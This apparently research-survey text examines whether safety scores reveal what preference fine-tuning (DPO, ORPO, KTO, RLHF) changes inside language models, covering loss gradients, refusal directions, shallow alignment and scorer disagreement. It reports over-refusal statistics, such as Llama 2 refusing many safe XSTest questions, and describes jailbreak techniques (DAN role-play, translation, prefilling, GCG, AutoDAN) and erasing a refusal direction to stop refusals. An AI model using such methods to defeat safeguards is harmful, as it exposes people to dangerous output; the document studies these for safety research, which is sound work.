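# Do behavioural safety scores reveal what preference fine-tuning changes inside a language model?

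## Preference fine-tuning, safety scores and internal representations

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers collect better and worse responses to prompts and adjust a large language model to favour the better ones. They use it to make chat assistants more helpful and to make them decline dangerous requests. They mostly judge the result by counting how often the model refuses requests it should refuse and how often someone can get it to comply with such a request anyway. Other researchers study the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and try to find which of them cause a refusal. The question here is how much the counts reveal about that computation.

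### The order of training and its losses

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, including harmful material. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to reproduce example responses written by people or other models. Preference fine-tuning usually follows. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, describe SFT followed by preference fine-tuning as a standard part of model development.

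Experiments often depart from that order. Some researchers apply each method separately to a base model, while others further train a finished chat assistant, so a comparison between SFT and preference fine-tuning means something different in each case.

Each method has a loss, a number that training pushes down. For a prompt $x$ and an example response made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

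$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before the current one. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example. It contains no term for responses that the model ought to avoid, and Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, ran a small experiment on what follows from that. They trained OPT-350M, a model of 350 million parameters, on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, and tracked the probability of the rejected ones as well. Both rose together. Their explanation is that SFT moves the model towards dialogue in general, and bad dialogue is still dialogue.

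The oldest of the common remedies is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write responses that earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

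Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective and drops the reward model. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is short. For any reward, the model that maximises the expression above has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

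$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Now suppose that people choose between two responses with a probability that depends only on the difference in reward (the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons). Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and a loss remains that needs only the two language models. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, it reads

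$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss compares how much more likely each response has become relative to the reference model, and training widens the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the probability of each response can rise or fall.

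Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), the method of Hong and colleagues, keeps the SFT loss and adds a preference term to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

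The probability $P_\theta$ is computed from the average log-probability per token, so a response is not penalised merely for being long. In the ORPO paper's experiments on models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, the weight $\lambda$ was small, between 0.1 and 0.25. ORPO needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage. An experiment comparing ORPO with SFT therefore tests what an extra term adds to imitation. DPO has no imitation term, so a finding about one method is only weak evidence about the other.

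Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the method in *KTO* (2024), trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. The loss makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to a reference model. KTO belongs with the preference methods because, like them, it learns from both good and bad examples.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT, DPO, ORPO and three other objectives. Its formulas omit the reference model from the DPO loss and the odds from the ORPO loss. They may be shorthand for the losses used in the experiments, but if the code followed them exactly, the paper's "DPO" would be a different objective from the one that Rafailov and colleagues derived.

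### Scores that come from outputs

A behavioural safety score is a measure of safety computed from a model's outputs alone. The simplest is the refusal rate, the share of prompts in a test set that the model declines to answer. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. These requests are often disguised, for instance as role-play or by translation into another language. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

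Over-refusal is scored separately because a model that refused everything would get perfect scores on the other two measures. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured it in *XSTest* with 250 safe questions that use dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts with small edits, such as how to kill a person. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The model refused all 200 unsafe questions, one of them only in part. It also refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs.

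All these numbers need a decision about each response, and there are several ways to make it. String matching looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into safe and unsafe, or into refusal and compliance. A judge model is a general language model with written instructions for grading. Röttger and colleagues scored the same responses by hand, by string matching and with GPT-4 as judge. For the 200 unsafe questions the refusal rates in per cent, with full and partial refusals added together, came out as follows:

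| Model | By hand | String matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 100 | 95.5 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 96.5 | 67 | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 36 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 | 96 | 88 |

GPT-4 as judge gave Llama 2 with its original prompt 85%, below the 88% it gave itself, although the annotators found that Llama 2 fully answered none of the unsafe questions. String matching made a cruder error, counting a reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with condolences. On the safe questions, all three methods ranked the five configurations in the same order, so the two automated methods do detect large differences between models.

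The choice of scorer can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies three scorers to the same attack methods and target models. For an attack on Llama 2 that translated requests into a language with little training data, keyword matching gave a success rate of 92%, a fine-tuned classifier 50%, and a judge model 2%. No scorer was always the strictest. For DeepInception, which wraps the request in a nested story, the classifier counted no successes in 150 attempts, while the judge model counted 56. Determining which scorer made the mistakes would require independent labels for the individual responses.

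Changing the judge model has effects of a similar size. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), a single attack's success rate ranged from 6% with a Qwen judge to 88% with a Gemma judge. Part of that spread comes from differences in the attack itself, because the judge also guided the search for a working prompt and each figure comes from a separate run.

Studies of fine-tuning use different scorers for safety. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) score attack success with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and over-refusal with string matching. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a classifier from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, while Karouzos and colleagues report the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation service does not flag. A gap between two training methods can be meaningful when both figures come from the same paper, but when they come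 from different papers, it may be due entirely to the scorers.

Self-report questionnaires are another kind of score. Researchers ask the model about its own traits, values or states, usually with fixed answer options, and compare its answers with a key. Vennemeyer and colleagues use questions on the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They measure the probability that the model gives the answer a person with the trait would give, averaged over the questions. Although the questions are about the model's character, the score still comes from its outputs, as a refusal rate does. Vennemeyer and colleagues also warn against treating a stable result as proof that alignment in general has survived.

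### Reading and changing the inside

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen similar layers. At every token position, the model holds a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that passes up through the layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, using two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks) transform the vector at each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to depend on them. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. An internal representation is the pattern of activations that encodes some property of the input or of the model's upcoming response.

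The best-known finding about refusal in these terms comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They worked with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For a layer $\ell$, the method takes the residual stream $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of harmless ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

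$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} h^{(\ell)}(x).$$

The result is the refusal direction, and $\hat r$ is the same vector scaled to length one. Erasing the direction from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it, which leaves $h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$. In each of the 13 models they studied, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose erasure stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. This evidence is causal because they changed the activations and observed the effect on behaviour. However, it comes from finished chat models, so it doesn't show which stage of training introduced the direction.

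Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose results *Minionese* (2026) summarises, later found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. There is also evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks the ability or the request leaves too much unspecified. The directions differ, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, which may be why a single direction had seemed sufficient.

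*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by whether they were harmful. The two versions are the same if the model refuses exactly the harmful prompts, but they differ once training changes which prompts it refuses. A vector from harmful and harmless prompts could then reflect recognition of harm as much as any decision to decline. Researchers compare such vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

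Three other tools recur in this literature. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component's activations to produce a behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on a harmful prompt and a matching harmless one, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, or the reverse, and measures how much the tendency to refuse changes. Nguyen and colleagues do this with 256 pairs of prompts. They patch whole layers first, then use a faster approximation to rank the attention heads in the most influential layers, and finally use exact patching on the top-ranked heads and the MLP layers. The result is a map of the components that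 produce refusal, which they call a refusal circuit.

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$. If $v$ is the refusal direction, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusal and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards compliance. The size of $\alpha$ must be chosen carefully because a large value can damage the model's general ability. The model may then give no harmful answers only because it no longer produces coherent text.

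### Three questions about one training run

Discussions of safety training often conflate three questions: whether the model's internals changed, whether the change matters for safety, and whether a given score would have shown it.

Fine-tuning almost certainly changes a model's activations on at least some inputs, because it alters the model's parameters. Measuring that change is informative only with a comparison, such as SFT on the same prompts from the same base model. Otherwise, the difference could come from the data or simply from further training.

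An internal change matters for safety only if it affects what the model does in some situation that people care about, or how easily someone can undo its refusals. A refusal direction can rotate without changing the model's answers to any request or under any attack, so a probe or a cosine similarity cannot establish relevance to safety on its own. Steering, patching, and attacks of a kind that the training data did not cover can help test whether a change matters.

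Some safety scores can detect internal differences that others miss. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" and a model that distinguishes killing a person from killing a process could both score 100% on the unsafe half of XSTest. Only the safe half would separate them. Röttger and colleagues inferred from such contrasts, without examining any model's internals, that the models they tested rely too heavily on single words. A behavioural test can therefore provide information about a model's internals if its designers have a particular difference in mind. Röttger and colleagues also concede that XSTest has only "negative predictive power", meaning that failure demonstrates a weakness but success does not necessarily demonstrate a general strength.

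Nguyen and colleagues claim that the circuits they map "predict vulnerability profiles that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect". This seems too strong as worded, because they support it with attack success rates broken down by type of attack, which is a more detailed behavioural evaluation. Their argument does make it plausible that a single overall rate can hide a difference that a breakdown would expose. Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, measure how different objectives affect behaviour, offer guesses about the internal reasons, and call their analysis "empirical rather than mechanistic".

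A developer might train two models from the same base, one with SFT and one with preference fine-tuning, and find that the second has better safety scores. Is that a reason to think the second model produces its refusals differently, or more robustly? If the scores had been equal, would that be a reason to think the two models were alike internally? Neither conclusion follows logically from the scores, because many different computations can produce the same outputs on a finite set of prompts. The empirical question is how much models that developers actually train with SFT, DPO, ORPO, KTO or RLHF differ internally when their scores agree, and whether those differences affect how the models fail.

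## What the training losses imply about internal change

Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. Researchers can derive the gradients of SFT and DPO on paper before they train anything. How the resulting updates change a particular model's activations is harder to derive, and the theory gives only partial answers.

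### The gradients of SFT and DPO

For one preferred response, the SFT gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

and a small step against it makes that response more probable. The DPO loss depends instead on the gap between the two responses, the margin $m = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)$. The frozen reference model contributes nothing to the gradient, so the chain rule gives the expression that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

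$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with equal weight on each. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales both terms. It equals one half at the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference, and shrinks towards zero as the margin $m$ grows.

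A model can widen the margin while both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training moves the two log-probabilities as follows:

| | Start (reference model) | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred response | −20 | −25 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −22 | −60 |
| Margin $m$ | 0 | 33 |
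| DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Size of the push, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| SFT loss on the preferred response | 20 | 25 |

After this run, the preferred response is about 150 times less likely ($e^5 \approx 148$) and the SFT loss on it has risen, even though the run went very well as measured by the DPO loss.

The model in the example may still refuse. A log-probability of −20 is a probability of about two in a billion, which is normal for one exact wording of a sentence or two, so that wording made up very little of the model's total probability of refusing. Whether the model still refuses depends on whether its other ways of refusing also became less likely, and the DPO loss for this pair has no term for them.

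In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed the probability of the preferred response falling in real training runs, which they call "likelihood displacement". They produced it with a single prompt and single-token answers. After SFT on the preferred answers, they used DPO to train the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on held-out test data.

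Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's internal representations. They add up the final-layer activations over the tokens of each response and compare the two sums. The more the two responses overlap by this measure, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose, because training against the rejected response also trains against what the two have in common. When they removed the pairs with the greatest overlap from the refusal data, the loss of refusals largely disappeared, and this worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Their derivation treats the activations as free parameters, a considerable simplification, but the filtering experiment supports it. The derivation also implies that the same DPO loss can strengthen refusal in one model and weaken it in another, depending on how each model represented the responses before training.

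The rejected response's probability usually moves further than the preferred response's, and *SGDPO* (2025) offers an explanation. It divides each response's probability by its probability under the reference model and finds that the gradient is larger for the rejected response once its ratio is the smaller one. This is correct for the ratios, but the gradients for their logarithms are equal in size at every step, as the bracket in the DPO gradient shows, so the result depends partly on the scale. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a condition that avoids this problem. A DPO step makes a response more likely if people prefer it more often than the current model implies, and less likely if they prefer it less often than that, so even a good response can lose probability.

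*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) analyses a model that answers only "Yes" or "No" and updates only its unembedding matrix, the last layer, which turns activations into a score for each token. In this model, DPO's equal and opposite forces change the matrix rows for the two answers by exactly opposite amounts. A full network also changes in its earlier layers, so the stronger claim that DPO acts like a single steering vector needs evidence from interventions.

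### Why DPO may be a weak way to teach refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that these properties make DPO a poor method for safety training in particular. They treat a whole response as one choice with one score $s$, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability by exponentiating and rescaling. In these terms, SFT on a safe response $y_s$ follows

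$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x) = \nabla s_\theta(y_s) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla s_\theta(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the safe response's log-probability raises that response's score and lowers the scores of all responses in proportion to how likely they are. DPO subtracts the corresponding gradient for the harmful response, so the average over all responses cancels. The remaining terms raise the safe score and lower the harmful score, but don't act on the score of any other response. If a training step happens to raise the score of a third response, such as a harmful answer in a style that the training data lacks, that increase doesn't affect the DPO loss.

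They also object that the push fades too early. Once the safe response has gained enough on the harmful one, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is close to zero and the safe response stops gaining. How early this happens depends on $\beta$. In the worked example, the push had shrunk to 0.04 at a margin of 33, but with $\beta = 0.5$, the value in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it shrinks that far at a margin of 6.6. SFT's push also fades, because its gradient goes to zero as the probability of the safe response approaches 1. But SFT keeps pushing until the safe response is likely, whereas DPO can stop while the safe response is still unlikely.

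Zhao and colleagues' remedy, DOOR, combines SFT on refusals with a separate loss that makes harmful responses less likely. They compared DOOR and a variant, W-DOOR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, with SFT and DPO on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The main test was the prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 54.7% of the time before training, 21.0% after DPO, 7.1% after SFT and 3.4% after W-DOOR. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 34.6% of the time before training, 6.0% after DPO and 1.0% after SFT.

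The loss may not be responsible for all of that gap. The SFT model had trained on refusals that follow a harmful opening, which is almost the same situation as the attack, and Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of data also makes DPO much more resistant. The two methods performed about equally against other attacks. GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply, succeeded against Llama-3-8B 14.3% of the time after SFT and 13.3% after DPO. AutoDAN, which searches for fluent prompts instead, succeeded 13.6% of the time after SFT and 13.8% after DPO. A developer who ran only these two attacks would have judged the models equally safe.

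Measurements of token probabilities and activations fit the theory better than the safety scores do. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a refusal an even lower probability than the original model did, so the effect in the worked example can occur in actual safety training. Zhao and colleagues also plotted activations from the sixteenth layer of Gemma-2-2B for safe and harmful responses. The two groups were clearly separated in the W-DOOR model, while the DPO model's plot looked much like the original's. They used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not preserve distances faithfully, so this is only weak evidence that DPO changed the model's internals less than W-DOOR did.

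### The first few tokens of a response

The prefilling attack works because safety training changes the start of a response far more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with their base models on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. At each token of the answer, they measured how much the chat model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's. The difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

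Qi and colleagues also showed that a base model can appear safe if its answers begin with a refusal. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned in pretraining that text which begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore produce a very high refusal rate by changing only how answers begin. The chat version of Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate of zero on the same instructions, but its attack success rate rose above 50% when they began its answers with a number of harmful tokens.

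Qi and colleagues' explanation covers both SFT and RLHF. People writing SFT examples don't write harmful answers that turn into refusals halfway through. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT had gone through both stages, so the measurements can't show which stage caused the effect.

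Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, try to derive from the losses why fine-tuning acts mainly on a refusal's opening tokens. If the base model is already nearly certain how a refusal continues, training on the later tokens changes it little. Specifically, if it gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the token scores depend on the parameters. The argument applies to both SFT and DPO, but only at the start of training. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rose after the opening tokens but were nearer to 0.5 than to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, so it does not guarantee a smaller gradient. Lyu and colleagues accept that the data support only a softer version of their assumption.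 *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for SFT, RLHF and DPO by a different argument. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the training schedule makes a large difference to how far into the response safety training reaches, so the loss alone does not determine it. Staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as concentrated in the opening tokens, but its training method has the model write an assessment of the request before it decides. The largest differences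 from the unaligned model then appear around that decision.

"Shallow" in this literature refers to positions in the response, not to how many layers of the network have changed or what the model represents at later positions. The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts a response, inserts the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and uses a probe on the activations at those tokens. The further the harmful response had gone, the more easily the probe detected the harm, although the activations at the response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can thus carry a clear signal of harm while it writes the harmful text, and a score computed from the text would not detect that signal.

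### Alignment losses as measures of separation

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, make a more direct prediction about internal representations. Their starting point is that a preference loss resembles a test of how well one can tell good responses from bad ones. A divergence is a number for how different two probability distributions are. Let $\mathcal{D}^+$ be the distribution of preferred responses and $\mathcal{D}^-$ that of rejected ones. For KTO, the lowest loss that any model can reach is

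$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - D_{\text{TV}}(\mathcal{D}^+ \,\|\, \mathcal{D}^-),$$

where the total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A related method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), matches another standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the same way. For DPO they prove only a bound. In a simulation with two bell curves moving apart, the divergence that DPO implies levelled off sooner than the others, which led them to expect weaker separation from DPO.

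Haldar and colleagues then prove that, at the optimum, KTO and BCO shift probability towards responses that are more typical of the preferred set, and that a classifier built from the resulting model labels every prompt correctly as safe or harmful. They believe this also holds for DPO but have no proof. The theorem does not cover activations, because its classifier uses the probabilities that the model gives to responses, and many different arrangements of activations could produce the same probabilities. It is plausible, but not proven, that safe and harmful prompts also move apart in the activations, and Haldar and colleagues tested this by experiment.

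They trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the activations for safe and for harmful prompts. This distance is zero when the two clusters of activations coincide and grows as they overlap less. Each cell in the table below gives the distance, followed by the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | DPO | KTO | BCO |
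|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91; 6.15% | 3.71; 13.27% | 6.50; 4.66% |
| Llama 2 7B, after SFT | 2.01 | 3.67; 21.15% | 4.06; 3.27% | 3.43; 0.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20; 5.00% | 1.76; 4.23% | 2.91; 1.73% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02; 87.69% | 5.01; 40.38% | 8.94; 3.08% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10; 4.62% | 4.25; 0.96% | 11.77; 0.58% |

The prediction holds in most cases. KTO and BCO increased the distance in all five models, and DPO usually increased it least. DPO hardly changed the distance in Gemma 2 2B and slightly reduced it in Mistral 7B.

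The distance predicts the attack success rate much less well. Haldar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between the two across their configurations, so distance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in attack success. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, KTO and BCO produced success rates within half a percentage point of each other, but the distance was nearly three times as large after BCO as after KTO. Of the three Llama 2 7B models, the one that resisted every attack had the smallest distance. Both cases are evidence against inferring internal separation from the attack success rate.

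The training data mattered as well as the loss. In ordinary preference data, both responses to a safe prompt are helpful, but one is better. Haldar and colleagues built a second dataset in which the rejected response to a safe prompt is a refusal, so that the model learns when not to refuse. On Llama 3.2 1B, using the second dataset raised the distance after BCO from 2.79 to 6.50, but after DPO only from 2.53 to 2.91.

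None of this distinguishes preference fine-tuning from SFT, because Haldar and colleagues didn't train a model with SFT alone. A model that learns by imitation to refuse harmful prompts and answer safe ones must also tell them apart, and its clusters might separate just as far. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, with experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It acknowledges that different divergences may lead to different training dynamics on finite data, so results about the optimum don't establish where an actual run ends up.

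### Equal scores with unequal internals

Two systems can both get a perfect safety score and still differ inside, as a very simple model of refusal shows. Suppose that two models each compute a harm signal from the prompt and refuse when it exceeds a threshold, which is 2 in model A and 3.9 in model B. Every harmful prompt in the test set produces a signal of 4 in both models, so both refuse every time and score 100%. If someone rewords the prompts so that the signal drops to 3, model A still refuses all of them, but model B answers them all.

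The refusal rate shows only whether the signal is above the threshold, not how far above. That distance was 2 for A and 0.1 for B, and it determines how much a harmful request can be disguised before each model stops refusing. A different behavioural test could recover some of this information. Harmless prompts with a signal of 2.5 would show that A is the model that over-refuses, and a series of increasingly disguised requests would locate both thresholds. If the probability of refusing rose smoothly with the signal, the probabilities on the original test might already show the difference between the models, even though the refusal counts do not.

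*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem for a class of models that includes autoregressive language models. If two such models assign exactly the same probability to every output for every input, their final-layer representations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation, given a mild condition on how varied the representations are. Complete knowledge of a model's output probabilities would therefore determine its last layer almost entirely. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where much of the research on refusal takes its measurements.

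The guarantee fails when the outputs agree only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output distributions can be made arbitrarily close in KL divergence without changing either model's representations, even though no linear transformation relates the two sets of representations. They exchange the positions of the output labels in the representation space, move the matching inputs with them, and then make both models increasingly confident. Both models put nearly all their probability on the same answer, so the remaining disagreement becomes negligible. A refusal rate is a far coarser measure of agreement than KL divergence, so matching refusal rates don't guarantee linearly related representations either.

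These constructions prove only that a gap between scores and internals is possible, not that SFT or DPO produces one. The thresholds of 2 and 3.9 are invented, and nothing in either loss assigns the higher one to DPO. Nielsen and colleagues deliberately chose awkward pairs of language-model-like functions, whereas two fine-tuned versions of one base model start from identical representations and may stay close together. In their experiments, image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset had dissimilar representations despite similar accuracy, but on synthetic data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations, and current language models are very wide. The gradient arguments likewise show only that, under DPO, a refusal can lose probability and training can stop early. How often this happens, and in which layers, depends on the base model, the data and the schedule.

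## Refusal rates and attack success after supervised and preference fine-tuning

In published experiments, DPO has made some models safer and others less safe, and in at least one case it left a model's behaviour unchanged. The gradients allow all three outcomes. The outcome seems to depend on what the training examples teach, the starting model, the preference method (DPO or ORPO), and how long training lasts. Some of the disagreement between results also comes from the scorers.

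### Six objectives on ordinary task data

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a particular job, and it may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the training objective affects how much resistance to harmful requests a model loses. They trained five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on maths word problems (GSM8K), engineering questions (from SuperGPQA), legal reasoning or cybersecurity advice. Every run used the same learning rate and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000.

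The researchers tested SFT, DPO, ORPO and three variants of SFT. Conditional fine-tuning puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker in front of each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit instruction to misbehave to about half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when asked. KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from a frozen reference model. The researchers then attacked each model with five prompt templates, such as a request to play an unrestricted character called DAN ("do anything now") or to translate the question into Zulu before answering.

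After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives gave similar results, which depended mostly on which model was trained. The curves separated at around 200,000 tokens. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, attack success then rose most steeply under SFT and DPO, while ORPO ended with the lowest rate. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, attack success after 800,000 tokens was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting, so it may have stayed more resistant to attacks partly because it had learned less.

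Their own averages only weakly support this account. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over attacks and training budgets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
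| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
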